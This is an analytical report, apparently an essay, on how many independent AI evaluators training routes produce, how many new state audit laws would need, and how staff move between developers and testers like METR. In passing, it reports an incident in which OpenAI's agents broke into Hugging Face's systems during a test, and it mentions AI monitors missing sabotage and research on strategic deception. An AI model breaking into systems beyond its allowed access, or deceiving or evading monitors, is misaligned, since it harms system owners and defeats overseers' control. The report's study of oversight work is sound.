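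Funding also varies. Unlike METR, the consultancy Accenture receives money from Anthropic to embed evaluators, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture's staff may learn the same skills as METR's, but under a contract that Anthropic, the company they are evaluating, could decline to renew. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, and it set itself a target of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

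### METR's ties to Anthropic

In autumn 2026 critics argued that METR was too close to Anthropic to judge it fairly. If they are right, people who train at METR may pick up the same bias without ever working for a developer.

In the most sweeping attack, a September post on X, Bass (2026) argued that METR depends on the value of Anthropic stock, because Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, holds more than $7 billion of it and funds much of the AI safety world. He also described METR as being on Anthropic's payroll.

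That last claim is wrong, since METR accepts no funding from AI companies. Its named supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and AISI, but not Good Ventures. However, the list ends with "many others", and some of the money comes through pooled funds, so the original donors are not always visible. The list also includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. METR also earns a little from a contract with the EU AI Office.

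A weaker complaint, that some of METR's supporters gain when Anthropic does well, is therefore harder to dismiss. METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees does not mention investors. This tie is much looser than a salary, though, and a donor who wanted favourable reports would have to get them from an organisation that has just contradicted Anthropic in public.

Bass also complains that people move between the same few organisations and share the same outlook. The fourteen careers in the argument about METR's staff partly support this. A newcomer who learns from colleagues with such similar backgrounds may never hear a good case that METR is testing for the wrong dangers.

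In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises how personal conflicts of interest are handled in AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations that METR helped to develop. AEF-1 covers evaluation team members who currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but it doesn't specifically cover a job that ended last month, past consulting or a pending offer. By comparison, the journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

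He gives two examples from METR. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, but METR could truthfully answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, credited Cunningham, but its AEF-1 checklist did not list his recent job at OpenAI.

The problem goes beyond METR. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion, contributed to its safety report on GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, took an investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule Goodfire out for that alone.

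METR's general policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Bak-Coleman found the job talks in METR's own disclosures, so the policy worked as intended in that case. But disclosure only warns readers. An evaluator who hopes to be hired still has a reason to please the company, and months of work in its offices are an excellent chance to impress it. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology go further by letting a panel member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on recommendations that the tie affects.

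METR also helped to shape some of the rules it now checks. Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea of responsible scaling policies, in which a developer commits to safeguards before its models reach dangerous levels of ability. Because of that history, METR's staff know in detail what the policies were for, but they may also be slower to conclude that the whole approach was a mistake.

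Bak-Coleman's hardest point to answer is that evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient, and no checklist can remove that incentive. METR has partly conceded this. Good relations with companies were one reason it offered participants in its Frontier Risk Report a "silent exit". New evaluators at METR learn to work within compromises like this, and they need colleagues who will tell them when a compromise has gone too far.

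## How many evaluators do these routes produce, and how many are needed?

The routes outside developers probably bring between 20 and 110 people a year into independent evaluation. The outside checks that Illinois has enacted and Massachusetts is considering would need about 27 full-time staff if they applied to five developers. Both figures rest on guesses that could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Neither figure accounts for experience, and a new graduate can't replace someone who has already run several evaluations.

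### Places on each programme

Figures are missing for most of the programmes below, including some that probably take dozens of people a year.

| Programme | Places | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 120 in one cohort | summer 2026 | MATS |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | missing | | |
| Astra | missing | | |
| ERA | missing | | |
| LASR Labs | missing | | |
| Pivotal | missing | | |
| ARENA | missing | | |
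| SPAR | missing | | |
| Apart Research | missing | | |
| International Programme on AI Evaluation | 40 | February to May 2026 | the programme's home page |
| Harvard's AI safety course | about 70 | autumn 2025 | the head teaching assistant |
| Stanford, Rhode Island and Southern California courses | missing | | |
| Oxford doctoral studentships | 4 to 8 a year | yearly plan | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
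| AI Rapid Response Fellowship | missing | | |

AISI and METR have no rows because they hire people as vacancies arise.

### From places to evaluators

MATS has advertised cohorts for summer 2026, autumn 2026 and January 2027. Three cohorts the size of the summer one would provide 360 places a year. The low case assumes only two cohorts, or 240 places. For the other full-time fellowships (Anthropic's, Astra, ERA, LASR Labs and Pivotal), the low case assumes 100 places in total and the high case assumes 300.

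ARENA, SPAR, Apart and the short university courses are not counted separately. They mostly prepare people for a later programme, so including them would count many people more than once.

The next step is to estimate the share of fellows who do evaluation projects. In summer 2026, MATS mentors ranked 189 applicants, and evaluation mentors ranked 60 of them, or 32%. Some of those 60 will have joined other streams, so the low case uses 25%. The high case uses 35%, because projects on other subjects, such as monitoring, teach many of the same skills. Both cases assume that the other fellowships resemble MATS, which may not be true.

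The least reliable number is the share of these fellows who then take a job in independent evaluation. Others join developers, go back to university or do a different kind of safety research. The assumed share is 10% in the low case and 30% in the high case.

The total also counts some people more than once, because 21.5% of fellows have done more than one fellowship. If each of them did exactly two, every 100 people would fill 121.5 places, so the number of people would be about 18% lower than the number of places.

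University programmes add a few people. In the low case, the Valencia programme never runs again and one Oxford doctoral student in four becomes an independent evaluator. In the high case, 10 of 40 Valencia students and four of eight Oxford students do.

Finally, employers hire and train some people who have done none of these programmes. METR had about 30 staff in April 2026 and 35 by August, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. That pace would add 15 people a year, though some would be support staff, former fellows or people from developers. The low case assumes 10 direct hires a year across all the independent employers, and the high case assumes 40.

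| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| MATS places a year | 240 | 360 |
| Places on other full-time fellowships | 100 | 300 |
| Share doing evaluation projects | 25% | 35% |
| Fellows doing evaluation projects | 85 | 231 |
| Share taking independent evaluation jobs | 10% | 30% |
| Fellows taking such jobs | 8.5 | 69 |
| The same, less people counted twice | 7 | 57 |
| From university programmes | 1 | 14 |
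| Direct hires trained on the job | 10 | 40 |
| **New independent evaluators a year** | **18** | **111** |

Most of the gap between the two cases comes from the fellowships, mainly from the share of fellows who go on to evaluation jobs. That share differs threefold between the cases, while the number of places differs less than twofold. Published data on where evaluation fellows went to work would therefore improve this estimate more than data on cohort size.

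These figures are for newcomers, before subtracting the people who leave. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and METR has 35 people in all. If there are 200 independent evaluators, including those at smaller organisations, and a tenth leave each year, the 18 newcomers in the low case would not quite replace the 20 who leave.

### What the laws and bills require

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in early July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum fine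 at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a developer has followed its own safety rules and made the disclosures the law requires. Massachusetts may go much further. *Senate No. 3224* includes a similar audit, but it would also make each large developer hire a third party to evaluate its frontier models for every category of catastrophic risk. The developer would have to do this within 30 days of publishing a risk report, and at least once every 120 days. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the evaluators would look for dangers that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. The findings would become public, but the state could not use them to stop a developer's work.

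The Massachusetts proposal may fail within weeks, because the economic development bill that contains it will lapse unless both chambers pass it by 5 January 2027. The House version has no AI provisions. Negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a compromise since 30 July, but Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that they still hadn't agreed in early December. Anthropic supports the proposal, while OpenAI wants other states to copy Illinois.

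In Congress, the best-known proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced as H.R. 9925. Its auditors would judge whether the largest developers' safety practices are good enough, as well as whether the developers follow them. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, an article for the AI policy site Transformer, Irwin (2026) thought the bill unlikely to pass in this Congress. Trahan has since published a revised version without Obernolte's formal support.

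By early December, the FRONTIER Act had two serious rivals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the Act.

| Law or proposal | Outside check | Who would do it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | annual compliance audit | third party | law; audits start in January 2028 |
| Massachusetts proposal | annual audit, plus a risk evaluation at least every 120 days | third parties | in negotiation; lapses on 5 January 2027 |
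| FRONTIER Act | audits of safety practices | IVOs | revised; not passed |
| MONITOR Act | approval before a model's release | IVOs | introduced in the Senate; not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | tests before internal or public use | government staff inside developers | discussion draft |

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any federal bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January. The choice between IVOs and civil servants affects training as well as oversight. If a bill like the SAFE AI Act passed, much of the demand for evaluators would come from CAISI, which might draw staff from METR and its peers.

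Six American companies are also an immediate source of demand for evaluators. On 29 September, they signed a White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), and in December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. This promise is voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

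The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that two developers could meet the same commitment with checks of very different quality. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so strict rules on qualifications would probably suit her, but her concern is valid. If almost any consultancy qualifies, developers will find auditors easily, but the shortage of skilled ones will lower the quality of the audits.

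Some states are starting to write qualification rules for AI auditors. California has created a registry of auditors and will prohibit anyone not on it from offering an AI audit, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia has asked a commission to recommend a licensing scheme. Such rules could reduce the number of eligible auditors at first, even if they later encourage more people to train.

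### How many staff the audits would take

Suppose the Massachusetts proposal passes and covers five developers. Each would need one audit and three evaluations a year, for a total of 20 engagements. If each engagement takes eight people two months, the total is 320 person-months a year, or about 27 people working full time.

The figure of eight people for two months is only a starting guess. METR drafted a report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in ten days, but that report covered only two threats. A Massachusetts evaluator would have to cover every category of catastrophic risk and would probably need specialists in biology and cybersecurity.

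The audit team could also be much larger. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* He argues that outsiders can't check a role that nobody on their side understands. Taken literally, this would require an enormous team at a company with thousands of staff. Having one expert for each kind of work instead might require about 15 people.

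The number of evaluators needed also depends on the number of models. The Massachusetts text seems to let one evaluation cover all of a developer's frontier models, but evaluators might have to test very different models separately.

| Case | Engagements a year | Person-months each | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers, Illinois-style audits only | 5 | 16 | 7 |
| Five developers, teams of four for one month | 20 | 4 | 7 |
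| Starting example | 20 | 16 | 27 |
| Five developers, two models each | 35 | 16 | 47 |
| Five developers, teams of 15 for three months | 20 | 45 | 75 |
| Ten developers, two models each | 70 | 16 | 93 |
| Ten developers, two models each, teams of 15 for three months | 70 | 45 | 263 |

The cases with two models assume one audit per developer and three evaluations per model.

An audit and an evaluation count as equal amounts of work in the table, though they probably aren't. OpenAI's head of US state policy, Donnie Fowler, told Ryan that the Illinois audit is like an annual car inspection, whereas the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. Fowler was arguing against the Massachusetts proposal and had reason to exaggerate, but someone can check a company's records without building a thousand test runs.

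That difference affects who can do the work. An experienced auditor from accounting or cybersecurity could probably learn to do much of an Illinois audit, and there are many such people. But audits account for only about 7 of the 27 staff in the starting example. The other 20 would need to be able to evaluate models, and people who can do that are much harder to recruit from other professions.

Real organisations would need more people than the table suggests, because evaluators also have to build new tasks, repair software and train colleagues. If this left 60% of their time for engagements, the 27 would become about 44. Engagements may also bunch together. If all five developers released a risk report in the same month, five teams of eight, or 40 people, would have to start at about the same time.

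METR embedded six staff at Anthropic. As a rough check, six assessors at each of five developers would make 30, close to the 27 in the starting example. But the six at Anthropic first concentrated on how far AI was speeding up research, so a broader assessment might need more.

Salaries would be a small part of the problem. At $286,000 a year, the bottom of the range METR has advertised, one engagement of 16 person-months would cost about $380,000 in pay, and all 20 would cost about $7.6 million. That is roughly a ninth of the funding commitments METR alone raised in the six months to August 2026.

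### The evidence of a shortage

Barnes told Business Insider that METR would ideally grow to many times its size and could raise the money, but couldn't find enough people. Her colleague Neev Parikh said the shortage already limited which questions METR could study, and that he would be very happy if the field grew tenfold. METR pays very well, so low pay is not an obvious explanation. Barnes was recruiting when she gave the interview, and an employer that wants to grow many times over will always feel short of people. Still, if METR were short of money, it would be odd for her to tell possible donors otherwise.

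Irwin similarly argues that too few people have the skills to staff an IVO regime as demanding as the Massachusetts proposal, and that training more may take longer than many expect. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told her that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved. Nat Purser of AVERI called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask", but not insurmountable. Frazier and Purser both work on building this profession, so they know it well but also have some interest in others thinking it needs help.

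*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026), a newspaper column republished by the accounting site CPA Practice Advisor, says the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". This is fair if a profession means agreed qualifications and standards. But people at METR, Apollo Research and AISI already do much of the work, and Illinois has given everyone until 2028 to prepare.

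There could still be a shortage of evaluators, even though the low case above would supply 27 people within two years, because existing evaluators are already busy and the new laws would add to their work. METR gets requests for help from governments, companies and even religious groups, and its embedded work at Anthropic and OpenAI now takes up some of its time too. Meeting demand in the larger cases would also take more people than the whole field can spare.

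Some of the apparent shortage of evaluators may be due to limited access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testing windows are short and connections to the models are limited because developers lend their models voluntarily. Some testers reported getting days where they used to get weeks. Five people with two months and a good connection may accomplish more than 15 with one week, so a law that guaranteed access would partly make up for a small workforce. An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, also treats hiring as only one of the factors in whether METR does more audits, along with whether governments require access and whether they prefer to do audits themselves.

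Clear rules might also attract people. Chris Painter, METR's president, suggested that more employees of AI companies might join METR if a proper regulatory system existed, and that the field could then grow very quickly. But an IVO that hired its staff from OpenAI and Anthropic would fill its posts without training anyone outside a developer.

### Plenty of beginners, few people to lead

A rival explanation is that the field has plenty of beginners but too few experienced people. Many people clearly want to enter the field. About seventeen people applied for each offer at MATS in summer 2026, and more than 600 applied for the 40 places in Valencia. Meanwhile, AISI has few openings for juniors. If employers only needed more people, they could hire them quickly.

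METR's own history makes the second half harder to accept as it stands. By Barnes's count, only two or three of its current staff had held a full-time technical AI safety job before joining, so METR can hardly require years of experience in the field. It seems to be looking for very strong engineers with good judgement who can run an evaluation without much help, and developers want the same people.

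So "experienced" probably doesn't describe the people who are scarce, at least at the point of hiring. But Kidd's point about managers still applies: an organisation can absorb newcomers only as fast as its experienced staff can supervise them. If a third of METR's 35 staff could each take on one newcomer a year, METR could absorb about 12 a year, which is close to the rate at which it grew between April and August 2026. Doubling the number of fellowship places would not raise that limit.

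Audits would have the same problem. If two people in every team of eight must have led an evaluation before, the starting example needs about seven such people. METR, Apollo and AISI could probably provide seven between them, though their other work would suffer somewhat. The largest case would need about 66, and the whole field probably doesn't have that many to spare.

Fellowships also cannot produce leaders in time for the first deadlines. Someone who starts MATS in January 2027 and stays for a six-month extension will finish around October, just early enough to join an Illinois audit as a junior in 2028. With two years of practice after the fellowship, they might lead one in late 2029. Employers who want more leaders by 2028 will have to promote existing staff or hire from developers.

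### Can AI do the work instead?

AI can already do a great deal of the reading. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, METR investigated about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done, many of them millions of tokens long. It relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis and spent roughly $400,000 on them, according to Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*

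A transcript of one million tokens has very roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person 65,000 hours, or about 36 years of full-time work. METR got through the 1,300 transcripts for about what it might pay one evaluator for a year.

METR could not be sure of the results, though. It warned in its report that the agents were often unreliable, and its investigators had few ways to check whether one AI was accurately reporting what another had done. People therefore still have to choose which findings to check by hand and notice when a fluent summary doesn't fit the evidence, which a beginner may find harder than reading the transcript.

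Using AI this way also makes an evaluator more dependent on developers. METR repeatedly had to ask OpenAI, the company it was investigating, to raise its token limit, which went from 40 million to 400 million a minute. An auditor with fewer staff and more AI would spend less on wages but might need such favours more often. Open-weight models would reduce this dependence but provide somewhat weaker help.

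AI has done worse at deciding what to test. In a November 2026 study, METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Models are getting better at this too. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. A design can apparently be competent without being worth running. If this progress continues for a year or two, the November result will be a poor guide to what evaluators do in 2028, when the Illinois audits begin. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish, because the tasks can't be scored automatically.

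For now, AI probably saves more junior work than senior work. If it halved the work of the six juniors on each eight-person team but saved the two leaders no time, each engagement would need the equivalent of five people. The 20 engagements would need about 17 full-time staff instead of 27. The number of leaders would stay at about seven, while the number of juniors would fall from 20 to 10. Testers could do more audits with their current staff, but they would have fewer of the jobs in which juniors learn to lead.

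## Do graduates end up working for developers anyway?

Some graduates do go on to work for developers, but there is no good published figure for how many. Training programmes mostly count graduates who work "in AI safety", a category that includes both evaluators at METR and members of OpenAI's own safety team. The two groups may do very similar research, but only the METR evaluators could serve on an outside audit of OpenAI.

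The best-known figure comes from MATS, which announced in 2025, while recruiting for its ninth cohort, that 80% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. It counted more than 200 alumni at a list of employers that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, AISI, the research institute RAND, Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. The first three are frontier developers, but MATS did not say in the announcement how many of these alumni work for them.

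The other figure in circulation comes from a review of 647 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, which found about 4.5% of them, or around 30 people, at frontier developers. This low figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it leaves out everyone who was clearly on a developer's safety team, where a trained evaluator would be most likely to go.

Even if both figures are right, they settle very little. Here are two invented classes of 100 graduates:

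| Where they work | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | 10 | 25 |
| Other safety work outside developers | 30 | 50 |
| A developer's safety team | 40 | 5 |
| Other jobs at a developer | 5 | 5 |
| Outside AI safety | 15 | 15 |

In both classes, 80 people work in AI safety and 5 have other jobs at developers, so both fit the published figures. But developers employ 45 people from Class A and only 10 from Class B.

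### The 2024 survey of MATS alumni

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities.

A reader asked whether "alignment or control" included safety jobs at developers. MATS replied that people in those jobs had generally chosen that category. About 35 respondents chose it, and any number of them could have worked at Anthropic or OpenAI.

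The low response rate is a second problem. If 72 people were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and 85 of them didn't answer. About 56 respondents were doing alignment work in a job or on their own. The share for all alumni could be as low as 36%, if none of the other 85 did such work, or as high as 90%, if they all did. Neither extreme is likely, but people who had left the field had less reason to fill in the form.

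The capabilities figure also changed after publication. MATS first reported 7%, based on five people, then found that two of them had not finished the programme in the period it was studying. Two of the other three had answered only in September 2024, too late for the main statistics. Including them would make the figure 3 of 74, or 4.1%.

Respondents also chose their own labels. According to MATS, one of the jobs labeled as capabilities work was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which clearly fits. Another was at an incubator for startups meant to improve AI safety, which many people would have called safety work. Ryan Kidd of MATS discussed the blurred line between the two in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution.

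MATS has since used career data that follows alumni over time, which shows about eight people in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. The 2024 survey implied a ratio of 35 to one, even excluding independent researchers. Part of the gap may come from later cohorts having different careers, but a gap like this would also appear if the survey had missed many of the people who went to work on capabilities.

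MATS's voluntary 2025 survey had 123 respondents, but it is no better for this purpose because the figures in MATS's unsigned analysis are inconsistent. The summary gives the share at an AI safety nonprofit or company as between 50% and 80% or more, depending on the cohort, while the table above it shows 83% to 100%. Some of those cohorts have only four or six respondents.

### Nine fellowships together

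The review of 647 profiles has a big advantage over the surveys because it didn't rely on people volunteering. Of the alumni, 218 came from MATS and 118 from GovAI, a policy research centre. The rest came from ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Apart, PIBBSS, Tarbell and IAPS. A few people had attended more than one programme.

These nine programs are an odd sample for studying evaluators. Tarbell trains journalists, and several of the others are mainly for policy researchers, who have fewer openings at developers than engineers do. The rate among people who can build a test harness could be much higher than the 4.5% average across all nine.

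The analyst who did the review called the career results "directional". He had produced them quickly, extracting the data partly with AI tools and judging by eye whether each person worked in AI safety. When someone asked him for a breakdown by developer and role, which would answer most of this section's question, he offered to revisit it.

His data on repeat fellowships is firmer. Overall, 11.1% of alumni went on to do another fellowship. The share was 20.2% for ERA and 6.9% for MATS. Anyone who records graduates' jobs six months after a programme will therefore find that some have not taken a job yet.

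### People who wanted a developer and didn't get one

MATS concluded that most of the 36 researchers in its April to July 2024 extension were aiming to work at a frontier developer, but it found no clear case of one who had succeeded. A low share of graduates at developers therefore would not prove that graduates prefer to be independent.

The evidence is thin, because only 16 people answered the survey about their plans and 18 took part in the follow-up about five months after the extension. By then, one of the 18 had joined a developer, in a technical job unrelated to safety. Six were doing independent research, four were doing PhDs and three were unemployed. At least one person who had hoped to work for a developer had no job.

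More than half of those surveyed worried about whether they were technically ready, and some mentioned that leading developers asked for three to five years of engineering experience. So in 2024 some people were outside the developers because they couldn't get hired. The developers have grown a great deal since then, so a similar group might well have more success today.

More than 40% of the first cohort of Anthropic's own fellowship went on to work at Anthropic. That rate can't be applied to independent programmes, but it is one of the few placement figures for a single named employer.

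### Moves in both directions

Graduates can also join a developer later, after some years as an independent evaluator. Two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 had done this. In his MATS biography, *Tomek Korbak*, Korbak lists Anthropic and AISI as previous employers. At AISI he worked on AI control and safety cases. Mikita Balesni had been a research scientist at Apollo, where he studied strategic deception in frontier models, according to The Org's *Mikita Balesni*. He was also a MATS alumnus. It isn't clear whether the third, Jasmine Wang, had also come from an outside evaluator.

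Ollie Matthews moved from AISI's control team to OpenAI's alignment team. MATS lists him under its OpenAI stream, so a former government evaluator now helps train fellows on a developer's behalf.

Paul Christiano's career is harder to classify. He worked at OpenAI in the 2010s and in 2021 founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. He joined CAISI in 2024, giving up a seat on Anthropic's oversight body to do so, according to Financial News (2026). In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI's business, and its safety committee. Financial News included the appointment in its discussion of a brain drain. He won't build models there, and a board that asks hard questions could be very valuable, but the US government lost one of its most experienced evaluators to an organisation whose models the government tests.

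People also leave developers for outside evaluators. William Saunders worked on OpenAI's alignment team before he joined ARC Evals, now called METR, according to ARC Evals' *William Saunders*. Joe Benton and Josh Engels joined METR from developers in 2026, as Tom Cunningham had earlier. Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung moved from developers to AISI. Leung had also helped found GovAI, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*.

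| Person | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Anthropic and AISI | OpenAI |
| Mikita Balesni | Apollo Research | OpenAI |
| Ollie Matthews | AISI | OpenAI |
| Paul Christiano | CAISI | OpenAI Foundation board |
| William Saunders | OpenAI | METR |
| Tom Cunningham | OpenAI | METR |
| Joe Benton, Josh Engels | developers | METR |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | AISI |

The number of rows in each direction doesn't show that moves between testers and developers are balanced, because the rows cover fairly prominent people with public biographies. A tester's staff page also lists only current staff, so someone who left METR for a developer usually no longer appears there, while a recruit from OpenAI is easy to spot.

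Other graduates never join a developer. Asa Cooper Stickland, an alumnus, is now a research scientist at AISI and has mentored for three fellowships (MATS, *Asa Cooper Stickland*). Jake Mendel left Apollo for a funder (Open Philanthropy, *Jake Mendel*), a loss to evaluation that a count of moves to developers would miss. Fellows whose mentors work for a developer don't necessarily join one either. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic mentored Marius Hobbhahn, who went on to run Apollo, according to MATS.

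Critics see the movement of staff between developers and evaluators as a problem in itself. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a "revolving door" between the industry and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that aims to make independent evaluation more credible. One of its examples is Page Hedley, who was a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and a programme director at a philanthropic fund, and now runs Guidelight.

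Most people who join a developer stay for at least two years. *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2* (2026) cites figures from SignalFire, an investment firm, that put the share who stay that long at 80% for Anthropic, 78% for Google DeepMind and 67% for OpenAI. If safety staff leave at the same rate as other employees, 20 of every 100 who join Anthropic will have left within two years, and 33 of every 100 who join OpenAI. Only some of those who leave will want to evaluate models from outside, so the number who move from developers to independent evaluation is probably much smaller than the number who move the other way.

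### Why people go

One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey explained in unusual detail why they were joining a developer, and gave most of the common reasons. They were about to pause a PhD to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic, mainly to do alignment work that could shape future safety research and policies, at Anthropic and elsewhere. They also wanted experience with frontier models and with engineering at a large developer, and mentioned career prospects and savings.

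Pay explains moves to developers better for some employers than for others. A job advertisement copied by Talanto offers $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher at OpenAI who would reduce the risk of losing control of advanced models. METR advertises $286,000 to $503,000, so base salary is a poor explanation for why anyone leaves METR. It is a much better explanation for departures from AISI, where technical staff usually earn £145,000 at most, and better still for MATS fellows, whose stipend comes to $76,800 a year, just over a quarter of the bottom of OpenAI's range.

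Developers give employees shares, which changes the comparison because METR has none to give. Employees normally receive the shares over several years, so those who leave early give some up. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026 over concerns about AI safety, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested, or become his to keep. He pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. Someone who waits for the shares before moving to a third-party tester may arrive with a large stake in a company the tester evaluates.

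Many newcomers to the field aren't mainly after money, though. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have done MATS without a stipend. Going unpaid for ten weeks is easier than doing so for years, but these alumni will clearly accept less to do work they believe in.

Access to models probably matters more to good researchers than an extra $50,000. Developers' staff can study unreleased models whenever they like, while an outside tester may have one for ten working days. The gap has narrowed for leading evaluators. In 2025, OpenAI described giving AISI helpful-only models, unreleased versions of its safeguards, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. METR staff embedded at Anthropic now also see a great deal. A recent graduate at a university or small nonprofit sees none of this, and could reasonably conclude that all the interesting evidence is inside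 the developers.

Computing power is a weaker reason to join a developer than it sounds. Some researchers in the 2024 extension worried about paying for it if they worked alone on grants. But most MATS fellows didn't use their full allowance, and running an evaluation takes far less computing power than training a frontier model. It should matter mainly to people whose research needs very large training runs.

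Visas get less attention than they deserve. About half of MATS's participants come from abroad, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed in the 2024 extension mentioned visas or location. Someone doing independent research on a grant has no employer to sponsor them. A foreign graduate who wants to stay in San Francisco may therefore accept a large company's offer for the visa, before considering pay or research interests. AISI also sponsors visas, which gives Britain an advantage, but only with people willing to live there.

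A sense of **mission** can draw people to developers or away from them. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's commitment to safety appeared to have attracted some top engineers, and that its staff valued their autonomy and the company's culture of intellectual debate. A person who believes Anthropic will build dangerous systems more carefully than its rivals has a good moral reason to work there. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gives a moral reason for leaving developers. He had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, but thought coordination was important and had too few people working on it.

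Mentors and contact with developers probably also affected where some fellows applied. Alumni in the 2024 survey got the most from mentors with more experience and more time, and several of those mentors worked on safety at developers. During the extension that year, MATS arranged a visit to Google DeepMind's London offices, where fellows could discuss and pitch their projects.

For new fellowship graduates, however, the number of vacancies probably matters more than any of these. AISI has few junior openings, and METR can take on only so many newcomers. A graduate with an offer from Anthropic and none from METR isn't really choosing between them. Experienced evaluators do have a choice, so shares and access are likely to matter more to them.

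### Is a move to a developer's safety team a loss?

In an older version of this argument, critics feared that training programmes produced more researchers than there were jobs, and that some of those researchers would end up making AI more powerful. Kidd (2023) responded to them in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* and treated both fears as real concerns.

Defenders of the programmes often argue that even if some graduates go on to work on capabilities, the programmes can still improve the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers. Suppose the world has 10,000 people working on capabilities and 1,000 on safety. If a programme sends 500 graduates into each field, the ratio falls from ten to one to seven to one. But this argument only works if the ratio is what matters. If the 500 extra capabilities researchers bring dangerous models closer by a year, safety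 researchers have a year less to prepare, and a better ratio may not make up for that.

Either way, the ratio doesn't show whether evaluators stay independent. An evaluator who moves from METR to Anthropic's safety team still counts as working on safety, so the ratio stays the same even though METR has lost an evaluator.

The best argument for evaluators joining developers is that insiders can fix problems. An outside tester can report that a monitoring system misses a certain kind of sabotage, but someone on the developer's staff has to rebuild the system. Insiders also see models during training, when Hobbhahn fears that a misaligned model could already do harm. Former evaluators also know what outsiders need to see. If OpenAI's contact for METR had never run an evaluation, METR would probably get worse answers.

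Korbak's case seems at first to support this. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and Korbak, who had evaluated models for the British government, was among those who dealt with METR. Balesni was working across companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. Both were using what they had learned outside and helping others check on their employer.

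OpenAI then fired Korbak and two other safety researchers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell which account is true, but either way, OpenAI could end all three researchers' work there in a day. It can also cut off METR's access, which would hurt, but METR's staff would still have their jobs and could still tell the public what had happened.

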